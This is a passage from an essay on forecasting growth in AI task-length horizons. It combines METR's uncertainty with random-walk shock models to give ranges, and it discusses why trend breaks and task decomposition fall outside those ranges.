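The record for AI is too short to estimate K, so its value has to be assumed. A K of one doubling a year is 0.69 in the natural logarithms that Farmer and Lafond used, a little below their estimate for DNA sequencing. Half a doubling is 0.35, close to their estimate for memory chips. In doublings, the 95% margin from shocks is 1.96·K·√τ. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squares of this margin and METR's. For example, after one year with K at one doubling, the lower margin is √(0.88² + 1.96²), or 2.15 doublings. The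 central forecast is 3.33 doublings, so the low end is 1.18 doublings, or 2.3-fold.

| Assumed yearly shock | Growth after one year (centre 10-fold) | Growth after two years (centre 100-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5- to 52-fold | 30- to 2,800-fold |
| Half a doubling | 4- to 60-fold | 21- to 3,200-fold |
| One doubling | 2.3- to 85-fold | 10- to 4,600-fold |

With the larger shocks, a tenfold rise could take anywhere from about six months to two years. Correlated shocks would widen the range further.

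Task length may stop being a useful measure of AI ability before the trend ends. If Cotra's guess of 100 hours for the end of 2026 is right, a tenfold rise leads to 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. Cotra doubts that many tasks are that long. Debugging a failing test is a single job, but a six-month software project usually consists of shorter jobs that a team can divide. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any size by splitting them up, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in skill. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a six-month project well could itself take two months. A colleague at METR suggests instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take.

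### Why the ranges leave out a trend break

METR's interval shows how well past data determine a single slope. Each shock in the random walk moves horizons to a higher or lower level, and growth then continues at the same average rate. Because the shocks average zero, they partly cancel out, and their typical total grows only with the square root of time. A trend break changes the growth rate, so every later year adds to the error in the same direction.

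Over three years, the calculation with the larger shocks gives a central forecast of 1,000-fold growth and a range from about 50-fold to 250,000-fold. Growth could still fall well outside that range. If money or electricity ran short and horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow eightfold. If AI research sped itself up and horizons doubled 3.3 times in the first year, 6.7 times in the second and 13.3 times in the third, they would grow more than ten-million-fold.

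Raising K until the range covered both cases would hide the problem, because there is no way to determine from the data how large K would have to be. Farmer and Lafond could calibrate their noise on thousands of hindcasts, some of which spanned real breaks. AI time horizons have had one generally accepted break, in 2024, and perhaps another at Anthropic in late 2025. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of another break from its possible causes and state that chance separately from the error bars.
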